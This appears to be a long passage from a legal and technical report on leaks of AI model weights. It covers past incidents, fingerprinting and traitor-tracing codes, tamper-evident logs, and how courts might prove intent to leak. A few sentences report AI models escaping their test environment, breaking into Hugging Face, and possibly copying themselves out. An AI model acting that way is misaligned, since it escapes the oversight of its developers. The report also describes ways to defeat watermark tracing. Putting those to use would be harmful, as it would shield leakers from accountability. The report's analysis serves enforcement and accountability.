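All of these models belonged to small companies or were headed for some kind of public use. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it is a stricter test of whether accidents happen to firms that try to avoid them. It also objects to others copying its models' capabilities. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records the company's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities from its answers.

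In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within days. It first exposed a draft blog post about an unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reviewed the draft, which called the model Claude Capybara and warned of serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model, later known as Claude Mythos, and said it was the most capable the company had built. Then a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software with its models. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), this revealed proprietary technology and internal plans but no client data.

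Anthropic responded to the second accident far more aggressively than Mistral had to miqu. It used a copyright request to have more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. One programmer got around the takedowns by using AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages.

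In April an online group gained unauthorised access to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Lindner, a security specialist interviewed by Fortune (2026), reasoned that if a random group on the chat service Discord could get in, China already had. That was a guess, and gaining access to a model is different from copying it. No one reported a loss of weights in either the Claude Code exposure or the Mythos intrusion. Mistral's early customers had the files, so one employee could make the model public permanently, whereas an intruder who can only send questions to a model on someone else's servers loses access once the owner closes the account.

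These failures are only indirect evidence about weights, because a packaging error can easily add source code to a public download but is much less likely to add hundreds of gigabytes of weights that a company stores elsewhere. They do show that a company with strong commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can make elementary mistakes. A company can also benefit from such a mistake. The exposed draft gave Mythos a great deal of free publicity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI later dismissed Anthropic's promotion of the model as "fear-based marketing". But nothing suggests that Anthropic exposed the draft on purpose.

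A leak deserves more suspicion when accidental leaks are rare. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of losing its weights by accident in a given year and a 0.5% chance of staging a leak. If weights appear online, the chance that the company staged the leak is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 20%, before anyone looks at the details. If better security cut the accident rate to 0.1%, that chance would rise to 83%. These figures are invented, and a real investigator would not know either rate. But they suggest that security rules would both prevent accidents and make an accident a less believable excuse.

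### Who was identified

The responsible party is easiest to identify when it comes forward, as OpenAI did after its model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. No public account names who first took or posted the files in the weight leaks below. The last two rows, included for comparison, involve no known loss of weights.

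| Incident | Holder and likely route | Developer's motive for wanting it public | Developer's response | Anyone identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Unknown holder; reported leak before launch | Some; it was about to publish anyway | Official release went ahead | No |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Anlatan; outside theft | None apparent; it sold subscriptions | Takedown notices and a disputed accusation | Only a 4chan user, unnamed |
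| LLaMA, March 2023 | Probably an approved applicant; staged by the applicant, with careless loss by Meta | Some; it favoured open models | Takedown notices; no account of the cause | No |
| miqu, January 2024 | An early-access customer; insider theft, on Mensch's account | Publicity, against lost sales | A joking request for credit; no known takedown demand | Mensch blamed a customer's employee but named nobody |
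| Claude Code source, March 2026 | Anthropic; careless loss of code | None apparent | More than 8,000 copies removed | Anthropic, through its own error |
| Mythos access, April 2026 | Anthropic; unauthorised use by outsiders | None apparent; it had restricted access | No takedown needed, as no files were reported taken | Only as an online group |

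## Tracing a leaked copy to the person or firm that held it

Meta and Mistral had given their weights to outsiders before the leaks, so each had some idea of where to look. A developer can narrow the search further by putting a different fingerprint in each copy and recording who received it.

*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a tracing system for models that several organisations train together, uses fingerprints to trace leaks and a separate ownership watermark, the same in every copy, to prove who owns the model. An ownership watermark helps when someone has renamed a stolen model and sells it as their own. It adds almost nothing once the developer has admitted that a leak is genuine. Some papers, including *AdaptPrint* (2026), also use "fingerprint" for a model's natural traits, such as patterns in its weights or behaviour. Every exact copy shares those traits, so they cannot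 show which recipient leaked the model.

An investigator needs the weights to read some watermarks but can read others from the model's answers to secret test prompts. After a public leak, anyone can get the weights, so either kind works. The second kind matters more when a thief keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) proposes using both. The owner first sends test prompts to the suspect service, uses the results to obtain access to the weights, and then tests the weights more thoroughly. But whoever runs the service may notice the test prompts and retrain the model to answer them differently. Li, Wang and Liew (2021) call this a spoil attack in *Merkle-Sign* and knew of no watermark that was secure against it.

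### Marking a copy and reading the mark

A method from November 2026 shows how the whole process can work. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, designed it for models that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. Many of the largest models now have this structure. The steps are roughly these:

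1. The developer designs a code with 16 positions, each of which can take one of four values. That allows 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different codes. It also chooses a secret trigger phrase for each position.
2. For every value at every position, it trains a small set of changes to the weights, 64 sets in all. Each set makes the router pick a particular, rarely used expert when the trigger phrase comes at the start of a prompt. Without the phrase, the set should have little effect.
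3. For each new customer, the developer draws a code at random, adds the 16 matching sets of changes to its unmarked base model, and enters the code and the customer's name in a register.
4. When a copy leaks, the developer types in the trigger phrases and observes which experts the router picks. It can also subtract the base model's weights from the leaked ones and calculate which of the 64 sets make up the difference.
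5. It looks up the recovered code in the register.

Marking copies takes little computing time. Training the 64 sets took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another on a single data-centre chip, and assembling a customer's copy then took between 0.6 and 3.2 seconds on a desktop processor. A developer would therefore struggle to justify sending out unmarked copies on the grounds of computing time.

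Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models with roughly 7 to 31 billion weights. They made 50 marked copies of each and recovered every position of every code, both from the router and from the weights. In the weights, the sets of changes that a copy contained scored above 0.9998 and the others about 0.0001, on a scale where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The method still named the right customer every time with 10,000 customers on the register. Using only the text of the model's answers, it recovered 234 of 240 complete codes, with 128 test prompts per copy.

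Across tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and reading, the marked models kept an average of 96.9% of their original accuracy. The coding score of one model, Moonlight, fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, a drop that a paying customer might well notice.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) instead marked a model by teaching it to give unusual answers. Each mark pairs an ordinary-looking English prompt with a sensible but unlikely answer that is one token long (a token is a word or part of one). They taught 24,576 such pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, without significantly reducing its general performance.

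To tell recipients apart, the developer gives each copy a random selection of the pairs. In one experiment, each of 2,048 pairs had a 24.3% chance of going into any given copy, so a copy would contain about 498 of them. If that copy leaked and gave all 498 answers, another recipient's list would match about 121 of them by chance. The developer accuses the recipient with the highest score, and a gap that large makes a wrong accusation unlikely.

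### Retraining, compression and merging

People who download a leaked model often retrain or compress it, and someone may also do so to avoid blame. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of code positions after retraining their marked models, but they retrained for only 300 steps on two pieces of text at a time, far less than a serious user would do. Nasery and colleagues retrained on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers. About 77% of the pairs survived when they had inserted 1,024 pairs, and just over 60% survived when they had inserted 8,192.

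The evidence can survive the loss of four marks in ten. Suppose a developer inserts 100 prompt-and-answer pairs, and an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving each expected answer. By the formula that Nasery and colleagues use, the chance that the unrelated model gives 60 or more of them is below one in a million. Such a result is strong proof of ownership, but to prove that a particular recipient held the copy, the developer must also compare that recipient with everyone else on the register.

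Quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory, seems to be a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues rounded weights to two or three bits each, depending on the method, and could still recover marks by comparing weights, even though the models were often useless by then. The leaked miqu files had roughly three to six bits per weight, so rounding alone probably wouldn't have destroyed a mark this durable. Cutting out parts of the model made the router test less reliable, but comparing weights still recovered every code.

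There is less evidence about merging a marked model with an unrelated one. *EverTracer* (2025), which concerns an ownership mark, describes its own tests of merging as limited in scope. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that several marks in one model remained readable after repeated retraining of all its weights. These marks identify the people who contributed to a model, not those who received it, but the design would be useful to an enforcer because each contributor can check a mark with a private key, without the original model. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the developer must keep the base model secret but use it in every test, so an outside expert would have to be trusted with the base model or take the developer's word.

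All these researchers chose which attacks to test, so their results probably make the methods look somewhat more robust than they are. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't afford to train an equivalent model or copy the original's abilities on a large scale. That assumption is reasonable for a small customer, but not for a rival laboratory or a government.

### When recipients combine their copies

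If recipients pass on their copies intact, a ten-bit code is enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart, because ten bits give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Recipient 613, for example, gets 1001100101, which is 613 in binary.

The scheme fails if two recipients compare copies. Recipient 5 has the code 0000000101 and recipient 6 has 0000000110. They can see that their files differ in two places, and by mixing the files they can produce 0000000111. That is the code of recipient 7, who was not involved.

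A collusion-resistant code avoids this by spreading the evidence over many more positions. The best known is from Tardos's *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). For each position, the developer secretly draws a probability, then gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. When a copy leaks, the developer scores every recipient. In the version that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González use, a recipient who shares a leaked value that had probability p gains √((1−p)/p) points, and one who doesn't share it loses √(p/(1−p)). Sharing a value that only 10% of recipients have earns 3 points, while sharing one that 90% have earns a third of a point. An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out on average, leaving a score near zero. The scores of at least some colluders rise as the code gets longer, because the leaked values came from their copies.

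The required code length depends on c, the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, and ε, the acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* gives the original length as 100c² ln(1/ε). If ε is one in a million, ln(1/ε) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. Withstanding three colluders then takes 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits, compared with ten bits for the simple code.

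The one-in-a-million figure applies to each innocent recipient separately. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person could be as high as one in a thousand. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) uses ε for that overall chance, and its formula for n recipients is 100c² ln(n/ε). Keeping the overall chance at one in a million takes 18,900 bits, again after rounding up the logarithm. Anyone who presents such a figure in court should say which of the two chances it describes.

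Later codes are much shorter. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, cut the length by a factor of about four. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) reports that others had reduced the constant from 100 to less than 5 in some cases involving few colluders. A constant of 5 would shorten the 18,900-bit code to about 930 bits.

Even 930 bits is far more than the 32 bits in Liu and colleagues' default code, which has 16 positions. Yet with that code they always identified at least one participant when they averaged the weights of copies from up to 30 of 100 customers, 8 of 1,000 or 5 of 10,000. A longer code raised the limit for 10,000 customers to 20. They also report tracing a group of 100, but there were only 100 customers, so any accusation would have been correct.

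Such a short code can work because averaging leaves extra information in the file. If two of five colluders have a certain value in their codes, the averaged weights contain about two-fifths of the corresponding change, and the developer can measure that fraction. Tardos's code doesn't rely on this information. It is meant to work however the colluders combine their copies, as long as they can't change a position where all their copies agree. Liu and colleagues tested only averaging, so their figures don't guarantee anything about other attacks.

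The longer codes work only if merging two networks preserves any answer that both gave, which is also doubtful for AI models. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González warn that merging can change such an answer, though their tracing still worked on a small image classifier. An expert witness could therefore give the error rate measured in a particular test but would have trouble defending a theoretical one.

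Colluders can also run their copies side by side, without merging them, and withhold any answer on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues found that with 2,048 copies, 2,048 pairs were enough to catch at least one of three such colluders almost every time. Only about 29 pairs would be in all three colluders' copies, but each colluder's list would include all 29, while an innocent recipient's would include about 7. The number of pairs needed rises steeply with the size of the group. Nasery and colleagues think large groups are unlikely, because running several models for every question multiplies the computation required. That argument is weaker for a public leak, since people who average their copies and post the result need to do the averaging only once.

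In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to make combining copies pointless. They rearrange some of the weights differently in each copy, so that the changes cancel out when the copy runs alone. If two recipients average their copies, the changes no longer cancel out and the image quality drops. On one standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the score rose from 23 to 79.

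### A marked copy and its recipient

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the copy that leaked. If 40 engineers at a customer share one copy, the fingerprint identifies the customer but can't distinguish among the engineers. The developer could fingerprint each engineer's download separately, which would take only a few seconds per download, but a thief might have used an innocent engineer's account.

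Deniable leaks are harder to trace when the developer is a suspect, because it holds the unmarked base model, the trigger phrases and the register. It could leak the base model and claim that a thief broke in or removed the marks. But if every outside copy had a durable mark, an unmarked leak would point towards the developer's own systems. A careful developer might therefore prefer to leak a copy with a customer's mark. With Liu and colleagues' method, it can rebuild any customer's copy from the register in a few seconds, and nothing in the file would distinguish it from the one the customer received.

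A leaker could also try to avoid being traced by releasing an earlier version of the model. *BlackCATT* (2026) notes that a participant in shared training might leak a slightly worse version from before the marks were fully in place. A developer's own staff usually have many versions saved during training and little reason to mark them.

Research on tracing mostly deals with dishonest customers, so researchers can assume that the developer is honest. Shao and colleagues explicitly state that the party assigning the marks is trusted and honest. An enforcer investigating a deniable leak can't assume this, because the developer's honesty is in dispute.

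### Asymmetric fingerprinting

Cryptographers working on digital media recognised the risk of framing in the 1990s. If a seller and a buyer both have the buyer's marked copy, finding it in public doesn't prove which of them released it. *Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Schunter, 1996) addressed this problem. *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Waidner) describes an asymmetric scheme as one in which only the buyer knows the marked copy after the sale. If the seller later finds that copy, it obtains proof of whose it was.

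In outline, a customer chooses a secret code and gives the developer a sealed, signed version of it. The two then run a cryptographic procedure that puts the code into the model without showing the developer the code or the finished copy. If the copy leaks, the developer reads the code from the file and takes it to an arbiter with the signed record. The developer could hardly have learned the code except from a leaked copy, so the customer can't plausibly claim the developer fabricated the evidence.

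A customer might still refuse to cooperate with an investigation. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation*, note that an earlier scheme required the accused buyer to take part in the trial to deny the charge. Their scheme gives the seller enough evidence to convince an arbiter without the buyer's participation, which would be useful against a customer that had gone out of business or moved abroad.

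Asymmetric schemes are harder to combine with Tardos codes, because the buyer is supposed to generate the code, but the code depends on probabilities that the seller keeps secret. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* explains that earlier protocols could not be applied directly for this sort of reason, and proposes one that can be.

File size is also a practical obstacle. *Communication Optimal Tardos Based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* measures efficiency as the size of the file divided by the total data sent. At two bytes per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, so at an efficiency of one-tenth the two sides would have to exchange 56 terabytes for every copy. The paper presents a scheme whose efficiency approaches 1 for large files, though the cryptography may still need a lot of computing.

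Most of these schemes were built for films, music and other media, and adapting them to language models would take work. *ZK-Trace* (2026) partly adapts them to a narrower kind of model, one that monitors interference with satellite navigation. It combines collusion tracing with cryptographic credentials and a procedure for settling disputes.

An independent body could mark the copies instead, which would be simpler. It would generate the codes, assemble and deliver the copies, and keep the register, so the developer would never hold a customer's copy. But the body would need the base model, which could then be stolen from it as well as from the developer, and both the developer and its customers would have to trust the body's staff. Neither this arrangement nor asymmetric fingerprinting prevents the developer from leaking its own unmarked copy.

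### Access logs kept by an outside party

A record of who handled the weights would provide some information that a mark doesn't. An access log lists each time an account opens, copies or exports a file, with the date, the machine and the amount of data. Most large companies keep such logs for routine security, but a company that staged a leak could edit its own logs.

An outside party can help make edits to the log detectable without seeing the weights. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, and the developer's system automatically sends the latest hash to the outside party every few minutes. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match those the outside party holds. The outside party could be an auditor, a regulator or a cloud company, as long as the developer can't put pressure on it.

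Li and colleagues propose that developers register a time-stamp with a community of independent verifiers before publishing a model. The verifiers would each test a disputed model and vote on the result, to guard against conspiracy and perjury. A developer could protect its register of marks similarly, by depositing a hash of it with such a group before sending out any copies. It could not then rewrite the register after a leak to blame a different customer.

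Suppose weights with customer 613's mark appear online in June. The customer's log shows that its copy arrived in March and that nobody moved a large amount of data out afterwards. The developer's log shows that someone rebuilt copy 613 in May and exported it. The mark alone would have incriminated the customer, but the two logs shift suspicion to the developer. If the customer's log showed a large export and the developer's log showed none, the developer's claim that the customer leaked the weights would be much more believable.

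Logs can miss a copy of the weights, for example if an administrator makes it from an unmonitored backup or switches off logging during maintenance. What a court may infer from such a gap is a legal question. The outsider's hashes show that nobody changed an entry after it was sent, but they can't show that the entry was true. Logs also record which account was used, but not who used it or why. If a manager's account exported the weights the night before a leak, the manager may have been carrying out a plan, making a routine backup or unaware that someone had stolen the password.

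## Proving that an organisation intended the leak

An access log may record that a manager's account exported the weights the night before a leak. To punish the company for a deliberate release, an enforcer must also prove what the manager intended and show that the law treats that intention as the company's.

### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have used as a template for their criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. A manager who sends the weights to a customer whose server is open to the internet acts purposely if she wants the weights to become public. She acts knowingly if she doesn't want this but is aware that it is practically certain to happen. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if she fails to notice that risk but should have. Recklessness and negligence also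 require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so criminal negligence requires more than the ordinary carelessness that can make someone liable in a civil lawsuit.

| Route | Holder's state of mind about publication |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged release | Purpose |
| Staged leak | Purpose, concealed |
| Leak knowingly tolerated | Knowledge if the leak was practically certain; otherwise recklessness |
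| Careless loss | Negligence, or recklessness if someone saw the risk and ignored it |
| Insider theft | None, or negligence in guarding the weights; the insider acts purposely |
| Outside theft | None, or negligence in guarding the weights; the thief acts purposely |

Which leaks a ban on release covers depends on its wording. Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, and knowledge isn't enough. A ban on intentionally publishing weights would therefore not cover a company that merely let a leak happen. If the ban doesn't mention a state of mind, recklessness is enough. But the Code punishes a pure failure to act only if the offence expressly covers it or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A legislature that wanted to cover tolerated leaks would do best to include a duty to secure the weights.

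Staged leaks are easier to bring under a ban on deliberate release. Even a conditional plan normally counts as purpose, such as when a manager tells an engineer to let the files leak only if the regulator refuses a permit.

### Wilful blindness

A company that tolerates a leak will usually try to avoid knowing about it. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The leading American decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied a fryer. He missed the French company's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of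 the patents he had found.

The court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Eight of the nine justices thought a jury could find both in this case. They could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". A developer could do much the same by hiring a security auditor without telling the auditor about a customer it had been warned about.

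Ignoring a warning is not enough to show wilful blindness, because the court rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. Suppose a security chief strongly suspects that an engineer is copying the weights. She is probably wilfully blind if she orders her team not to open the transfer logs, but more likely reckless if she merely neglects to open them.

The doctrine also fits a leak in progress better than a future one. The Model Penal Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge of an existing fact, but it requires practical certainty for a future result. In the earlier illustration, a developer that gave its weights to 1,000 recipients faced a 63% chance of a leak. A developer that knew of that estimate and went ahead might be reckless, but it would not meet the Code's standard for knowledge.

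Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because facts that suggest wilful blindness often help to prove actual knowledge. An enforcer can therefore offer a jury the same evidence for both. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that, although the case was civil, its rule could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The rule would not help enforce a ban that requires purpose.

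### When an employee's act counts as the company's

US federal law attributes crimes to companies under a broad rule called respondeat superior, which *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021) describes as the basis of federal corporate prosecutions for more than a century. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a company is liable if an employee acted within the scope of their duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. One company argued that its employee had only wanted to advance his own career, but a federal appeals court upheld its conviction, reasoning that his promotion depended on the company's doing well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a company can be liable even if it expressly told the employee not to commit the offence.

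If an engineer whose job includes releasing models posts restricted weights to win the company more users, federal law could treat the leak as the company's crime even if every manager opposed it, though the company should escape liability if the engineer acts out of spite or sells the weights to a rival. Prosecutors can also decide not to charge the company. The Congressional Research Service quotes guidance that charges may be inappropriate for a single act by a rogue employee at a company with a strong compliance programme. A company that staged a leak would therefore try to make it look like a rogue employee's isolated act.

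The Model Penal Code and many states have a narrower rule that depends more on senior people. Another overview, also titled *Corporate Criminal Liability*, explains that a company can be guilty if its board or a "high managerial agent" recklessly tolerated the offence. The *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024) define such an agent as someone whose conduct may fairly be assumed to represent company policy. This rule suits tolerated leaks fairly well, because the engineer who posts the weights supplies the purpose, and a senior manager who foresaw the leak and did nothing arguably supplies the link to the company.

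Australia's Criminal Code goes further by letting prosecutors rely on tacit permission from the board or on a corporate culture that tolerated or encouraged the breach. That could help where nobody at a laboratory ordered a leak but everyone understood that one would be welcome.

Britain widened its own rule on June 29, 2026, when section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act made companies liable for any type of offence by a senior manager. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence. A company can be liable even when it is the victim, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). If Britain made it a crime to publish certain weights, a court might convict a company whose senior manager leaked them against its interests.

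None of these rules is easy to apply when knowledge is split among several employees. One engineer may know that a customer's server is exposed, while a salesperson knows that strangers have been asking the customer for the files. The Congressional Research Service describes federal law as less certain when a case depends on combining such pieces. A company that wants deniability therefore has some reason to keep its security and sales staff apart, though many innocent companies also do so.

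### Evidence of intent

Enforcers will usually have to infer intent from circumstances and rule out other explanations. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists three ways for weights to end up outside a company's computers: someone stole them, the company chose to publish them, or the model copied itself out. Blaming the model became a little more believable in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios.

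Motive is fairly easy to find but weak evidence. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law hinted at one in their letter to Meta, but many companies that would gain from wider use of their models still guard them carefully. The Justice Department guidance quotes a court that called benefit to the company "an evidential, not an operative, fact". A guilty company can hide its motive by letting the gain go to an affiliate that sells chips or cloud computing. It can also point to lost subscription income, which may be real even if the gain is larger.

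Earlier plans to publish are better evidence of what a company wanted, but a company that already planned to publish had less reason to leak. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, reportedly leaked before its open release. Meta could have achieved the same result lawfully by waiting. A plan is more suspicious if something had blocked it, such as a refused permit or a board vote. A guilty company can avoid putting its plan in writing, or write a memo rejecting publication for investigators to find.

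Poor access controls can be deliberate or careless. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted model, apparently by guessing its location, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted them there. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that the source of a leak becomes harder to identify as more people gain access. A company that wanted to disguise a deliberate leak could therefore give copies to many people and describe this as support for research.

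A sudden change in the controls is stronger evidence of intent than their general quality. The same document proposes a hardware limit on how fast weights can leave a data centre. With a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a 5.6-terabyte model would take 560 days to copy out. If the model leaked overnight, someone must have lifted the limit, bypassed it or used a copy held elsewhere. A guilty company could avoid leaving such evidence by keeping its own controls strict and leaking a customer's copy, which would carry the customer's fingerprint.

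The timing of a leak can be suspicious, particularly if it comes just after a regulator refuses a permit or just before a ban takes effect. But an employee angry about the refusal might leak the weights at the same moment without the company's encouragement. A company can also avoid suspicious timing by waiting until no such event is near, although it loses part of the benefit because models go out of date quickly.

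Internal messages are the best evidence when they exist. An employee at a company with no plan to leak may well joke that life would be easier if the weights just leaked, so a prosecutor needs something more specific, such as an instruction to make a copy outside the usual system. People planning a leak can talk in person to avoid leaving messages. But companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a US company can't use it to withhold any messages it has.

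An enforcer can look at how the company behaved after the leak. The Justice Department's charging factors include prompt disclosure, cooperation, discipline of those responsible and repairs to the company's controls. An innocent company can do badly on these factors. Mistral was the victim by Mensch's account, yet it joked about credit and apparently sent no takedown request. A guilty company can easily do quite well by sending a few takedown notices and dismissing an engineer as a scapegoat. Giving investigators the original logs and letting them question staff privately would be more convincing, because a guilty company would seriously risk exposure.

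### How much proof is enough

An ordinary civil claim requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which the U.S. Supreme Court treated as a constitutional requirement in *In re Winship*. American courts also have an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, which many states use for fraud. In *Addington v. Texas*, the Court required more than a preponderance, but not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, before a state could confine someone indefinitely to a mental hospital.

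*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to express standards of proof as percentages. Their answers averaged 54.4% for a preponderance of the evidence, 73.4% for clear and convincing evidence and 90.1% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Suppose that one in ten leaks at companies of a certain kind is deliberate, so the starting odds that a leak was deliberate are 1 to 9. For each piece of evidence, the enforcer multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence appears after deliberate leaks than after other leaks.

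| Evidence | Invented likelihood ratio | Odds that the leak was deliberate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1:9 | 10% |
| The company had a motive | 3 | 1:3 | 25% |
| Its access controls were weak | 2 | 2:3 | 40% |
| It sent no takedown request | 3 | 2:1 | 67% |

By the judges' averages, 67% is enough for an ordinary civil claim but too low for the clear and convincing evidence standard, and far too low for a criminal conviction. One more piece of evidence with a ratio of about 4.6 would raise it to 90.1%.

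Now suppose the company sends takedown requests for show. If guilty companies do this as often as innocent ones, the requests have a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 40%. An enforcer who didn't expect the trick would mistakenly count a request in the company's favour. The original ratio of 3 could mean that 60% of guilty companies and 20% of innocent ones send no request. In that case 40% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent do send one, so a request has a ratio of one half and would lower the enforcer's estimate to 25%.

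Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, both among guilty companies and among innocent ones. That is doubtful here, because a company that likes open models is more likely to have a motive and less likely to request takedowns, even if it is innocent. If the missing takedown request had a ratio of only 1.5 among companies with a motive, the final probability would be 50%.

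The result also depends heavily on how common deliberate leaks are. If one leak in a hundred were deliberate, the same evidence would imply only a 15% chance of intent. Nobody has good data on the actual rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so it evidently leaves out the NovelAI case. There is also no documented case of a developer staging a leak.

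Courts are wary of this kind of calculation. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* recounts the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's argument that mathematics can overwhelm the other evidence at a trial, and Judge Richard Posner's doubt that numerical estimates would help a jury. The calculation is probably more useful to an investigator deciding what to look for next.

### Missing records, the burden of proof and whistleblowers

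A court can stop a company benefiting from destroyed evidence by drawing an adverse inference. If records that the company should have kept are missing, the court may assume that they would have hurt its case. Kennedy's dissent in *Global-Tech* supports this reasoning, since he accepted that attempts to eliminate evidence of knowledge can justify inferring that knowledge. In the example with the staged takedown, if missing export logs were three times as common after deliberate leaks as after other leaks, they would raise the probability that the leak was deliberate from 40% back to 67%.

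Treating missing records as evidence of intent could be unfair to companies that lose them innocently. Small laboratories delete logs to save storage, and a competent intruder may wipe them, which would make the victim of a theft look guilty. Courts could reduce the unfairness by applying the inference only to records that the law requires and by hearing the company's explanation first. If the company had also been sending hashes of its logs to an outside party, an intruder could not erase those hashes, and they would help to show when the gap began. With these limits, the inference seems reasonable for a large developer, but it would still be harsh on a university department that had received a copy of the weights for research.

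A second remedy is to make the company prove part of its case. New Jersey already does this for some offences, where a company has a defence if it proves by a preponderance of the evidence that the responsible senior manager used due diligence to prevent the crime. Weissmann and Newman argue in *Rethinking Criminal Corporate Liability* that prosecutors should instead have to prove that the company lacked reasonable policies. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020) objects to convicting a company that took every reasonable precaution, because deterrence can't justify punishing it. A company may also be unable to prove that none of its employees leaked a file.

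The best reply is that the company controls the logs, the contracts and the staff, so it can show how careful it was far more easily than an enforcer can show that it was careless. It would not have to prove that nobody leaked the weights. Presuming that the company intended the leak would be a much bigger step, and in the United States *Winship* would probably limit that presumption to civil cases.

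Even in civil cases, shifting the burden of proof may change few results. After the staged takedown, the company in the example is 40% likely to be guilty, so it would win under the ordinary civil standard whichever side had the burden. It would lose if a law required clear and convincing proof of innocence, but so would other companies in the same position, and six in ten of them would be innocent. Shifting the burden would probably be more useful as a way to push companies to keep good records and produce them.

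Whistleblowers could make a bigger difference, because a staged leak always involves someone who knows about it. In the example, a credible witness, given an invented likelihood ratio of 5, would raise the probability of intent from 67% to 91%, slightly above the average threshold judges gave for a criminal conviction. With the staged takedown, the same witness would raise it from 40% to 77%. The Justice Department already tells prosecutors to focus on individuals early, partly because those individuals may provide information about others.

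Rewards and protection from dismissal could persuade more participants in a staged leak to come forward. If each participant independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two participants and 41% with five. If a reward doubled each person's chance to 20%, those figures would rise to 36% and 67%. A company staging a leak would therefore involve as few people as possible, but even with two participants, a good reward could make the plan quite risky.

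Rewards could also attract false accusations. A dismissed engineer might invent an instruction to leak the weights, or an engineer who had leaked them alone might claim to have followed orders. An enforcer can guard against this by paying only when a message, log entry or second witness supports the account, and by refusing to reward whoever planned the leak. Whistleblowers would be less help when an organisation tolerated a leak without ordering it, because there may be no instruction to report. A witness might know only that a manager had read a warning and done nothing, and the manager could claim to have forgotten it.

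## Leaks from states and state-backed laboratories

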